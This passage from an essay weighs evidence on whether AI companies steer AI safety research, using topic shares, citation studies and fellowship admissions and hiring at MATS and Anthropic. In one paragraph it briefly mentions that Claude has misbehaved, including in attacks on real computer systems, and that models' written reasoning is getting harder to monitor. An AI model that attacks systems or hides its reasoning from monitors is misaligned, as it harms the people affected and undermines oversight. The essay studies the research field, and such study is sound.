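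Strauss and colleagues also searched the whole collection for eight subjects they considered high-risk, such as medicine, misinformation and AI's influence on behaviour. They found 67 company papers (4% of the companies' generative AI research) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities'). These percentages are shares of all generative AI research, not just safety research.

| Subject | University papers | Share of university total | Company papers | Share of company total |
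|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

The rows add up to slightly more than the totals, probably because some papers matched more than one set of keywords.

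The gap between companies and universities is small. If the companies had matched the universities' 6%, they would have published about 26 more papers on these subjects in just over five years. The total variation distance between the two groups is 2.4 points when everything outside the eight subjects counts as a ninth topic. But that ninth topic hides the larger difference between alignment and ethics, so the distance depends heavily on how finely researchers divide the field.

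The gap also comes almost entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance, which doesn't fit a simple story about capture. Several of the universities have medical schools, which would explain some of the gap, and most of the medical and financial papers were not safety research even by Strauss and colleagues' definition. A lab that wanted to protect its products would have more reason to avoid papers on how they manipulate users or get facts wrong. Yet the companies devoted as large a share of their work to influence on behaviour as the universities did, and twice as large a share to accuracy. The counts are tiny, and a few more papers on behaviour could reverse the comparison for that topic.

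### Why a low university share matters

The labs' 4% is weaker evidence of capture once it is compared with the universities' 6%. Suppose a share this low has a probability of 0.8 if labs avoid awkward subjects. Someone who had not seen the universities' figure might give it a probability of only 0.2 if labs don't avoid them. The likelihood ratio would be 4, enough to raise a 20% belief in capture to 50%. But universities also do little of this work, so a low share should seem more likely without capture. If the 0.2 becomes 0.6, the ratio drops to 1.33 and the belief rises only to 25%.

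Most university researchers don't study these subjects either, so something other than a lab salary must keep them away. The measured shares are also low partly because of the keywords used to find papers. The search for medical papers looked for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper about patients that used none of these words. Strauss and colleagues report that no paper in either group covered addiction to AI or relationships with it, but their behaviour keywords included "addictive" and "persuasion" and had no terms for companionship or emotional dependence. If the keywords missed the same proportion of papers in both groups, the true shares would be higher but the ratio between them would stay the same.

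Universities also have a good excuse for publishing little about harms in use, because the labs hold the records of how people use chatbots. If access were all that mattered, the labs should publish much more than universities about these harms. They publish slightly less, which is more suspicious than the small gap suggests. Strauss and colleagues call the labs' secrecy about these records "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure." Users' privacy is another reason for the secrecy, and it does not depend on the labs' interests.

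Labs may have done some of the missing work. The study excluded system cards, the reports that labs publish about a model's abilities and risks, which sometimes cover persuasion. Labs may also do unpublished research on the harms that arise when people use their models.

Universities may be a poor comparison because they also depend on industry. Their researchers take company money, hope for access to models and move between university and lab jobs. If the labs have influenced both groups, the two will look alike however strong the influence is. The comparison therefore cannot test for capture of the whole field, and critics of the labs cannot cite the low university share as evidence of it.

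Strauss and colleagues blame the labs' priorities on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that gives great weight to unlikely catastrophes. In their view, this philosophy influenced the labs first and universities later, through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Researchers who chose alignment because they feared a catastrophe, and would have done so without the labs, have not been captured. Strauss and colleagues also hold a policy position that their finding supports. Their study, which comes from the AI Disclosures Project, recommends that labs share data about their deployed products with outside researchers.

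### Lab teams that changed subject

Interpretability teams at two labs have recently changed what they study. Anthropic's team used to focus on a long-term effort to fully understand how a model works. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that could contribute to safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that the team is well placed to solve and that matter for making advanced AI go well.

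Research with a quick payoff could be a sign of capture, because a company needs it to keep releasing models. Lindsey gives other reasons for doing it. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. As reading what a model writes becomes less reliable, looking inside it becomes more useful. The Anthropic team also investigates why Claude has misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems, and such findings can embarrass the company.

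These reasons are plausible, and anyone can check the facts about the models. They would be stronger evidence against capture if university interpretability researchers, who have no products to release, had made the same change at about the same time. Strauss and colleagues' categories would not have shown the change, because both the old and new work count as interpretability.

### What fellowships offer newcomers

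Fellowship projects are an early sign of the topics newcomers will bring into the field. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2 December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentors listed publicly by four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with its research themes. Garg, who had been applying for research assistant jobs in AI safety, treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn to do.

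Garg's collection is a useful starting point for measuring topic drift, but it comes from one date and shows only how topics were divided at that time. To test for industry influence, someone would need to compile the same list each year, apply the same labels, and record where each mentor works. If lab mentors' projects moved away from other mentors' projects and towards subjects that suit their employers, that would be evidence of influence. The collection also covers what mentors offered, which may differ from what fellows went on to do.

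The labs are directly involved in some of these offers. MATS's *Anthropic* describes a group of projects with mentors from Anthropic. The subjects include AI control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to), ways of supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check, and model welfare. Fellows can propose their own projects, and many receive money and mentoring afterwards to finish the research. Some of them then take jobs at Anthropic or OpenAI.

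A programme can favour established topics without any pressure from a lab. *Why I funded PIBBSS* notes that MATS chooses fellows to fit its established mentors. MATS lasts ten weeks unless a fellow gets an extension. The same piece estimates that people who connect new theory with experiments, and sometimes open new lines of research, would ideally train for 12 to 24 months. A short course run by independent mentors would probably produce few of them too. If the labs' favourite topics are also the established ones, a short programme helps those topics regardless of who pays for it.

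### Labels, timing and access

Loose classification is the easiest alternative explanation to check. In Strauss and colleagues' study, the model assigned each safety paper to a single category based on its title and abstract. Their definition of harms in use includes sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but the model put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment or other categories. Companies have studied sycophancy as a fault in how models learn, so the classification may have missed some of their work on harms in use. Strauss and colleagues also say that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, which could move papers out of the ethics category even though their subject is much the same.

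Two people who do not know where the authors work could relabel a sample of the papers, allowing each paper to count towards several topics. If many company papers moved from alignment to harms in use and few university papers did, the original labels would explain part of the gap. If the gap remained, loose classification could not explain it.

Some topics may have grown because new models made them easier to study. If so, researchers without lab ties should take them up at about the same time as lab researchers, and should get results. Under capture, people with lab ties would move first or further, and others would follow when grants or jobs appeared. Topics that are unwelcome to labs but have become easier to study are an even better test. For example, as more people talk to chatbots every day, emotional dependence on them becomes easier to study. If lab researchers took up every newly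 practical topic except those that might hurt sales, practicality would not fully explain their choices.

Access is harder to rule out as an explanation for the labs' priorities. The best test would be to give outside researchers the same access as lab staff and money from a funder with no stake in any lab, then let them choose their own questions. Someone other than the lab would have to select the researchers. If they chose much the same topics as the lab's own staff, access would be a good explanation. If far more of them than lab staff chose to study harms in use, the labs' interests would be a more likely explanation.

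A small version of this test may already be possible. In 2024, researchers released WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. If a lack of data had kept university researchers from studying the harms that arise when people use AI, they should have begun to publish more about them soon afterwards. A large increase would show that missing data had been holding them back. A small one would prove little, because WildChat lacks the detail that a company has about its own users.

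People who leave labs for independently funded jobs offer another comparison. If they keep working on the same topics with enough money and computing power to choose others, their old employer was probably not why they studied those topics. If many of them take up subjects that their former colleagues still avoid, the lab may have kept them from working on those subjects. Some will have left because they already wanted to change subject, so a study would need to ask what they had tried to work on at the lab.

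## Who cites whom

Reference lists show whose work a field builds on. They can reveal three things about a group of researchers. Dominance is how many citations the group receives. Insularity is how much more its papers cite one another than the group's share of the literature predicts. Neglect is the omission of relevant work by critics and outsiders.

The labs' large citation totals in safety research are weak evidence of capture, because a group can earn citations by doing useful work. If lab money had captured a field, researchers with lab ties might mostly cite one another and leave out findings that the labs disliked. These patterns are better evidence than citation totals, but both can also have innocent causes, since specialists in any field tend to cite other specialists.

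### The Citation Preference Ratio

Max Gnewuch and three colleagues studied how citations differ by funder in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. They examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and took the funders' names from the acknowledgements recorded in Scopus, a database of academic publications. One person identified the companies among the funders that appeared at least ten times. Software then matched the rarer names against a list of 216 companies.

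Their Citation Preference Ratio compares the citations that a type of paper receives with the number it would receive if authors cited every type in proportion to how many papers there are:

CPR = C ÷ (T × n/N)

Here C is the number of citations to papers with one type of funding, T is the number of citations to all papers, n is the number of papers with that type of funding, and N is the number of all papers. A ratio above 1 means that authors cite papers with that type of funding more often than expected from their share of all papers.

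Suppose a field has 1,000 papers, companies funded 100 of them, and each paper cites ten others in the field. If citations were spread evenly, the company-funded papers would receive 10% of the 10,000 citations, or 1,000. If they receive 2,000, their ratio is 2. The table gives two ways this could happen.

| | Everyone favours company-funded papers | Company-funded papers favour one another |
|---|---|---|
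| Citations from company-funded papers | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 650 of 1,000 (65%) |
| Citations from other papers | 1,800 of 9,000 (20%) | 1,350 of 9,000 (15%) |
| Total received | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Citation Preference Ratio | 2 | 2 |

The ratio is the same in both fields even though only the second is insular, so it measures dominance, not insularity. To detect insularity, researchers have to separate citations by who made them.

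In the real data, the ratio for industry-funded papers rose above 1 by 2021. The median industry-funded paper from 2018 to 2022 had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. A paper by a company's own staff may list no funder, and would then count as unfunded. The comparison therefore reflects company grants much more than research inside labs.

### Is industry-funded research insular?

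Gnewuch and colleagues measured insularity by taking the share of industry-funded papers' citations that went to other industry-funded papers and subtracting the average share of citations to industry-funded papers across all three funding types. The difference was 2 percentage points. Because that average includes the industry-funded papers themselves, their share was about 3 points higher than the average for the other two types.

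That gap is small, and the other two types of paper had larger gaps in favour of their own type. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of references going to industry-funded work grew by 41% in industry-funded papers, 44% in papers with other funding and 39% in unfunded papers. Gnewuch and colleagues call industry-funded research increasingly insular, but because the increase was similar in all three groups, it shows growing dominance rather than growing insularity.

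Industry-funded papers also cited the other two types less than average. Because the shares add up to 100%, a group that gives itself a larger share of its citations must leave a smaller share for the others, so this is not separate evidence of neglect.

The study also found that industry-funded papers cited slightly newer work. Their references were 4.8 years old on average, compared with 4.9 years for papers with other funding and just over 5 years for unfunded papers. A difference of about three months is too small to suggest that company funding makes researchers neglect older work. Nearly a third of the industry-funded papers were about language technology, where methods changed quickly after 2017, and that alone might explain the difference.

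Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about insularity in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*. They sorted AI conference papers published between 1995 and 2020 by the authors' employers, and found that industry teams cited other industry teams unusually often, which they called an "industry bubble". Academic teams favored other academic teams much less.

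Part of that contrast may be arithmetic, because Liang and colleagues compared each group with the average for all papers, and academics write most of the papers, so their habits largely set the average. Suppose industry teams give 40% of their citations to industry papers and academic teams give 20%. The rest go to academic papers, 60% from industry teams and 80% from academic teams, so each group cites its own side 20 points more than the other group does. If academics make 80% of all citations, industry teams will be 16 points above the average in citing their own side and academic teams only 4, which makes industry look four times as insular even though the two groups' preferences are equal.

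In *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) compared the methods, tools and datasets mentioned in academic and industry papers on language technology between 2000 and 2022. They found that the overlap grew, especially after 2018. More than half of the citations in industry papers always went to academic work, although that share has fallen since 2017. The growing overlap is consistent with companies pulling universities towards their own agenda, but it does not show which side moved.

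### Influence beyond citation counts

A citation does not show whether the citing authors took up an idea. In *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023) tried to trace ideas directly by following phrases from a paper's abstract to the abstracts of papers that cited it. For each phrase, they counted how many of the papers citing a big technology company's use of it repeated the phrase. They did the same for phrases in academic papers.

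Giziński and colleagues found that, on average, companies' phrases spread no better than academics'. But when they compared the same phrase in papers from different groups, it spread best from the big technology companies and worst from universities. They concluded that it is too simple to say that companies dominate the field. The second result still suggests that an idea spreads further when a famous company publishes it, though the company's paper may also have come with better experiments or free code. The method is crude. Its list of 251 especially contagious phrases included "paper" and "results", and only about 800 of the 166,455 papers came purely from big technology companies.

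Researchers can also depend on companies for models, datasets and comparison scores. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) traced where these came from in 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language technology. Of those papers, 87 built on a pre-trained model, and companies had made nearly all of those models. In each category, most of the cited works from 2022 had at least one industry author, compared with 13.3% of that year's papers in the field's main archive. Aitken and colleagues therefore put the reliance on industry at more than three times the expected level.

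That baseline is probably too low. It comes from *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023), which looked for authors from the 100 largest listed technology companies and so could miss private companies such as OpenAI. Aitken and colleagues counted authors from any business and found at least one on 44% of the conference papers they read. Against that baseline, a bare majority of datasets from industry would be unremarkable, but the dependence on company-made models would still stand out.

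Aitken and colleagues say that reliance does not prove capture. They think proving it would require showing that researchers would otherwise have asked different questions or discussed their results differently. They suggest comparing periods or subfields with more and less industry involvement.

Two studies differ on whether companies redirect research or merely attract attention. Both use a disruption index, which runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on, as if it had replaced that work, and low if they cite both. Liang and colleagues found that industry papers scored 42% higher than academic ones on average.

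Chow and Poon found the reverse in *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a 2026 student project at the University of Hong Kong that covers 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021. The table gives the adjusted probability that a paper was in the top tenth for its year.

| Authors | Top tenth for citations | Top tenth for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Academic and industry | 15.4% | 7.8% |
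| Industry only | 19.3% | 7.8% |

The studies all found that industry papers attract more citations. Their results on disruption may differ because they measured it differently. Liang and colleagues used industry's average score, which a few company papers that changed the whole field could raise without making a typical company paper more likely to be disruptive. Chow and Poon also covered far more than conference papers. Even if the disagreement were settled, the disruption index could not detect capture, because a company would score the same whether it steered a field towards its own interests or towards the truth.

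### Do labs earn citations by releasing models?

The labs' defenders can point out that researchers have to cite the models and software they use. Gnewuch and colleagues give the example of PyTorch, a free programming library from Meta that AI researchers everywhere use. People who cite its paper may have no interest in Meta's other research. In AI safety, someone who tests Claude for dishonesty will naturally cite Anthropic's description of Claude.

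Shared tools explain dominance well but insularity less well, because lab researchers and outsiders both cite a tool that everyone uses. Lab researchers might still cite their own company's work more if they used internal models that outsiders could not access. Researchers could check by counting only citations of findings and arguments, not those of models, datasets or software. If lab papers no longer cited one another disproportionately, tools would explain the insularity.

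The need to cite tools hardly explains why researchers neglect critical work, because using Claude in an experiment is no reason to leave out a relevant paper that criticises Anthropic.

Tools can also influence a field by limiting access and topics. If most researchers study the models that companies choose to release, they can only ask questions that those models allow. A citation count would not show whether they had wanted to ask other questions.

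### Why AI in general is a poor guide to AI safety

Safety papers are a small part of AI research, so the average for the whole field could hide almost any pattern among them. The studies also miss much of what safety researchers write. Scopus lacked usable records for the NeurIPS conference, so Gnewuch and colleagues used another conference instead. Giziński and colleagues note that standard databases leave out much of the work by organisations such as Anthropic, which often publishes on its own website. *Unintentional AI safety research* suggests that a significant part of safety research may appear on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers.

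None of these datasets goes beyond 2022, so they can't be used to measure the effects of Anthropic's growth or of the prospect of donations from its staff. Their funding categories also suit AI safety research poorly, since a grant from Coefficient Giving would count as independent even though its main donors were early investors in Anthropic.

The closest evidence on AI safety research is about co-authorship rather than citation. *What holds AI safety together*, by a group of doctoral students in social science, mapped co-authorship across 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were much more central to the network. The students concluded that the labs were surprisingly insular. They also found that more than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network, held together largely by people who had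 worked at more than one kind of institution.

Labs could look insular in this way because a large company can staff a project from its own teams and confidentiality makes it harder to work with outsiders. Its researchers may still read and cite outsiders' work. The sample is also doubtful, because the students chose the papers by hand, relying partly on reading lists that experts had compiled. A commenter pointed out that the MATS fellowship alone had contributed to about 185 papers. Some fellows list their university as their employer, which could make universities look more central than they are.

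The students decided against studying citations because older papers have had longer to collect them and an author may cite a paper to attack it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also chose co-authorship over citations, partly because citation data is noisy. These are real difficulties, but co-authorship data doesn't show whose findings a researcher ignores.

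### A citation study for AI safety

Nobody appears to have published a citation study limited to AI safety that records the authors' funders and employers. The first step would be to collect the papers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers and found roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude then read the ones that seemed clearly to be about safety, about 3,000 papers.

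This is a quick way to build a collection, but a poor way to look for neglect. A critic who works outside the established field may cite few of its best-known papers, so the search would miss them. Relying on citation counts causes a similar problem. A commenter discussing the project on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, admitted to overlooking the preprint versions of some interpretability papers because they had almost no citations. Readers may instead be citing the website versions, which contain extra results. A better collection would also draw on conference programmes, lab websites, fellowship project lists and forums, merge all versions of the same work, and count links in forum posts as citations.

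For each author, the researchers would record funders, employers and other ties to labs, as in a test of the funding effect. They should count self-citations and citations of colleagues at the same lab separately. If most of a lab's insularity comes from teams citing their own earlier experiments, it has little to do with industry as a whole.

For the comparison, researchers should then match each paper by someone with lab ties to one by someone without them, on the same narrow subject and from the same few months. They should also match the papers that each could have cited. Otherwise, an interpretability team might seem to ignore critics of AI companies when it had no reason to discuss them. Matching by topic would hide any influence that labs have over which topics researchers choose, so it can't replace a study of topic drift.

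To test for neglect, coders who did not know the authors would need to identify papers unfavourable to a lab and pair each with a favourable or neutral paper of similar age, subject and quality. The invented figures below show how often relevant later papers cite each kind.

| Citing authors | Unfavourable papers | Matched papers | Unfavourable ÷ matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lab ties | 4% | 5% | 0.8 |
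| Lab ties | 2% | 5% | 0.4 |

Everyone in this example cites the unfavourable papers less, perhaps because those papers are less useful. But researchers with lab ties cite them half as often as one would expect from other researchers' habits (0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5). Coders should also read the passages around the citations, because a lab paper that mentions a critic in a long list of names counts as citing her but may not engage with her argument.

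If the gap existed, comparing the same authors' reference lists before and after they joined a lab would help to tell conversion from selection.

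## Who gets into fellowships and jobs

Fellowships and labs choose most new AI safety researchers before those researchers have published much, so a study of papers leaves out the people they rejected. If selection favors people who trust labs to manage the dangers of AI, those people should get through each step from application to first job more often than equally able people who lack that trust.

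No fellowship appears to have published this comparison. A recent audit of 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published any follow-up of the applicants it turned away. Only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims about what graduates do next. Most programmes could follow up rejected applicants with little extra work, since they already score applicants and keep their contact details.

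### Who applies

Someone who distrusts Anthropic may never apply to work with its staff. A fellowship could therefore fill up with people who trust labs even if its reviewers were perfectly fair. Its staff could truthfully say that the applicants had selected themselves, but the group would still be selected for trust in labs.

To measure this, researchers need to know about people who could have applied but didn't. They could ask students on introductory AI safety courses how far they trust the labs, then record who applies where. A fellowship could also run an experiment by advertising its lab mentors to half of a mailing list and its nonprofit mentors to the other half. If people who distrust labs applied less often after reading about lab mentors, that would mean the labs' presence put them off.

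Pay may matter less to applicants than commitment does. In a 2024 survey of alumni of MATS's first four programmes, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. But only 46% of those alumni replied, and people who could not afford to work unpaid may never have applied. The stipend was then $4,800 a month, far below what labs now offer.

### Admission at MATS

MATS has published more about its admissions than most programmes. MATS (2026) analysed how it selected its tenth cohort, which started that summer. About 2,200 people applied and about 120, or one in 18, received offers. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below the minimum standard. Language models then graded the rest against written criteria. For people who wanted to run experiments on AI models, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical skills for 35% and soft skills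 for 15%. The top 600 or so then applied to particular mentors, who recruit alone or in groups called streams. Each stream ranked a shortlist, and the people near the top got offers.

The MATS application form also tested beliefs by asking applicants to rank AI risks. MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. According to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the aim was to learn whether people were working on AI safety "for the right reasons". The table divides 2,199 applicants into fifths by this score.

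| Agreement with the reference order | Average score | Share on at least one shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants who agreed most with MATS were four times as likely to be shortlisted as those who agreed least. The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants had taken part in made almost no difference.

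This is good evidence that people with certain beliefs about which risks matter most get into MATS more easily. The fourfold difference is not evidence either way about lab-friendly priors, such as the belief that labs can manage those risks.

Knowledge probably explains part of the difference. Someone who has read a lot about AI safety is more likely to know the expected order and to write a strong application. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* checked how much the belief score added to the skill score among 791 final-stage applicants who wanted to do experimental work (more than 600 because MATS let some people into this stage by other routes). When a shortlisted applicant was compared with one who was not shortlisted, the skill score alone ranked the shortlisted applicant higher 67.8% of the time. Adding the belief score raised this to 70.5%, but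 that improvement could be due to chance. So among applicants with similar skill scores, agreeing with MATS about risks helped a little or not at all.

The skill score, though, favours applicants whose experience matches their chosen streams. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains that MATS multiplied the research mark by 1 for directly matching experience, 0.85 for experience in a neighbouring area and 0.6 for distant experience. Because research counts for half of the score, an applicant with perfect research marks but distant experience lost a fifth of the maximum total. This is a sensible way to find people who can start work at once, but where a stream's mentors come from labs, experience in the subjects those labs favour raises the skill score, and a comparison of "equally skilled" applicants would hide that advantage.

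References may work in a similar way. A reference from an AI safety organisation was more strongly linked to reaching a shortlist than any other kind. These referees know what the work requires, so their opinion is useful, but a critic of the labs who comes from law or consumer protection would find it harder to get such a reference.

MATS also found that, in three cohorts, applicants with high scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, were more likely to be admitted, but their scores had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. If trust in labs also helped people get in but was unrelated to their ratings, skill would be a poor explanation for its effect on admission. This evidence would not be conclusive, because mentors rate only the people who got in. Those who got in with low coding scores must have impressed reviewers in some other way, so the test might still predict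 performance among all applicants.

### Who the mentors are

Mentors make the final admission decisions at MATS. They are volunteers, and MATS treats them, rather than the fellows, as its main client. A sign of selection by labs would be that mentors who work at labs prefer applicants who trust labs, while other mentors do not.

The clearest lab presence is the Megastream, a group that Anthropic and OpenAI run together. All 13 mentors listed in MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* work at Anthropic. They are a small share of the roughly 100 mentors in a MATS cohort, and we can't infer from them where the others work. But MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that the Megastream reviewed all of the roughly 600 final-stage applicants for experimental work, so lab staff had a chance to judge every one of them.

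The Megastream sent some of these applicants a five-hour engineering test, and 87 completed it. The six who got offers scored an average of 31.8, compared with 22.2 for the 80 whom the stream turned down. Engineering skill clearly mattered, which fits the stream's stated preference for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly". MATS has not reported whether applicants' opinions of labs made any difference, and six offers would be far too few to tell.

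MATS could test whether lab mentors favor applicants who trust labs without measuring the applicants' skill. Many people apply to several streams, so MATS could compare how lab mentors and other mentors ranked the same person. If lab mentors consistently ranked people who trust labs higher than other mentors did, the applicants' ability could not explain the gap, but the mentors' subjects might. MATS found that interpretability streams valued mathematics highly, while streams working on AI control and oversight preferred software engineering and soft skills. The comparison should therefore cover only mentors who work on the same subject.

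Mentors also rate fellows after admission on expertise, research, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment", according to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. These ratings mostly rise and fall together, which MATS attributes to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every mark. A fellow may therefore get a low rating for mission alignment because her research was weak, or a low rating for research because her mentor dislikes her opinions.

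These judgements matter because AI safety organisations rely heavily on references from people they trust. Few have enough senior staff to supervise newcomers, so a bad hire takes up time they can't easily spare. A fellow who does good work but falls out with her mentor over the mentor's employer could lose her best reference. To check whether such disputes affect references, a programme could ask another researcher to assess each fellow's final project without knowing who wrote it, then compare that assessment with the mentor's reference.

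### Programmes run by labs

A lab that runs its own fellowship chooses the fellows, suggests their projects, supervises them and decides whether to offer them a job. The table describes three programmes at Anthropic.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows Program | Four months | $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 a year | Engineers and researchers, including newcomers to AI |
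| Residency | Six weeks to six months | $350,000 to $500,000 a year | Professors, technical founders and senior engineers |
| Conceptual Reasoning fellowship | Four months | $100,000 to $167,000 in total | Experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law |

The Fellows Program is the largest and oldest of the three. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at the company. At that rate, about 70 of the 200 would join. Anthropic also provides about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing. Not every fellow studies safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks, including reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems.

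A 35% hiring rate is unsurprising for a programme that also serves as a long job interview. If Anthropic mostly hired the fellows who trusted it over others whose research was equally good, that would be evidence of selection for lab-friendly priors. Anthropic has not published a comparison of the fellows it hired and those it didn't.

The Residency recruits people who are already senior in other fields. Applications for the current round closed on 22 November 2026. Residents work with an Anthropic mentor on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, and Anthropic wants them to be able to continue in AI research afterwards, "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere". The shortest stay, six weeks, pays about $40,000 at the lowest rate, and six months at the highest rate pays $250,000. Anthropic argues that senior people from quantitative fields already know how to choose research problems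 and mainly need to learn about AI. Because they are senior, they could also influence the field sooner than a typical fellow, whatever they think of labs.

Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* has the most explicit test of attitude. It requires applicants to be "excited about the potential for AI to reason well about hard questions" and to have used Claude in their daily work. Fellows will evaluate and improve Claude, so an employer might reasonably want enthusiasts. But many people who study whether AI companies obey the law or treat the public fairly come from the disciplines it recruits from, and requiring excitement will discourage the sceptics among them. Someone can be excited about Claude's abilities and still distrust Anthropic, so this too is only indirect evidence about lab-friendly priors.

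### What early industry money leads to

A study of alcohol researchers suggests how a small early opportunity can shape a career even if nobody interferes with the work. For *The ‘snowball effect’*, Gemma Mitchell and Jim McCambridge interviewed seven researchers in 2019. All had first taken alcohol industry money early in their careers, between about 1970 and 2010. Most had applied for small grants themselves, often because a supervisor or colleague already had links to the funder. One needed a travel grant to present a paper at a conference. All seven said the funders had not interfered in their research.

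After their first grant, five of the seven researchers were invited to advise industry bodies, and all five accepted. Advisers often helped decide which other researchers got money. Five of the seven went to industry-funded events, where they commonly met employees of the big alcohol companies. The first grant also led to others, and some researchers received unadvertised grants through people they had come to know. All seven also won money from governments or charities, so their careers did not depend entirely on the industry, but one said that without an early grant "my career would have looked very different".

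Many of the researchers came to regret the damage to their reputations, and some stopped taking industry money, which is a reason to doubt that early funding always makes people loyal. The study is very small, relies on decades-old memories, and leaves out anyone who took the money and then left alcohol research. It has no comparison group, so it can't show how the seven would have fared with other funding. McCambridge had also taken part in public debates about industry money, which may have affected what people told the interviewer.

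People enter the AI safety network in a similar way. A fellow meets lab researchers through a mentor, who may keep supporting her work after the programme. A study could take fellows with similar views and records, some with lab mentors and some with other mentors, and count the grants, invitations to review applications and advisory board seats each group receives over ten years. If only those with lab mentors kept receiving such invitations from labs, the early contact would be a likely cause.

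### First jobs

The best-known data on where MATS fellows end up are poor. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 former fellows answered a survey, and MATS analysed the 106 who had attended its fourth programme or a later one. MATS gives no response rate and warns that successful alumni who had stayed in touch were more likely to reply. People who left AI safety, or who took jobs that other alumni might disapprove of, are probably missing. Of the 106, 33 came from the summer 2025 programme and had had little time to find a job.

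MATS does not define the affiliation categories in its results, and the percentages are not usable estimates of how many fellows work for labs. Between 50% and 100% of each group of respondents have a "frontier lab" affiliation, and between 83% and 100% are at an "AI safety org". In the most recent group, the figures are 100% and 94%, so nearly everyone would have to be in both categories.

A larger dataset covers 647 people from nine fellowships, about a third of them from MATS. Its compiler estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. This is the best available figure for how often fellows go on to do non-safety work at labs. It excludes the labs' safety teams, so the total share at labs is higher, perhaps much higher. The compiler used AI tools to extract the data, made quick judgements about who counted as working in AI safety, and described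 the results as a rough guide.

The field was smaller when MATS ran its earlier surveys. Of 72 respondents to the 2024 survey, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently, and one person worked on making AI more capable. Getting a lab job was already one measure of success. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors judged that 41% of 56 fellows could get an offer from a lab's safety team and 16% could found a new research organisation. One reader of the retrospective commented that MATS might be producing a cohort that "disproportionately wants to join scaling labs", meaning the companies that build ever larger models.

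Another critic, in a discussion called *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, argued that money alone would push MATS in this direction, because employers who want machine learning skills have the most resources and offer the highest pay, so they attract the most applicants. Defenders of the fellowships can reply that fellows go to labs because the jobs are there.

Counting vacancies would check this reply. Suppose labs offer 60% of the new AI safety jobs that fellows are qualified for. If 60% of the fellows who find work go to labs, the supply of jobs is enough to explain it. If 80% do, something else is drawing them there, such as pay, prestige or their mentors' contacts. The fairest comparison would be among fellows who had offers from both a lab and a nonprofit. Even if vacancies explained everything, industry money would still be shaping the field, since it pays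 for the vacancies, but this could happen without anyone favouring people who trust labs.

Some people in AI safety would see a high share of fellows going to labs as an achievement, because they want cautious people to be there when companies make dangerous decisions. If they are right, the fellows labs hire should be at least as worried about AI, and as willing to criticise their employer, as equally able fellows who go elsewhere. If labs mainly hire the fellows who trust them most, more placements would put few cautious people inside. A programme could check by asking fellows about AI risk and their trust in labs when they arrive, before they look for jobs, and then recording who hires them.

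### Favours before the job

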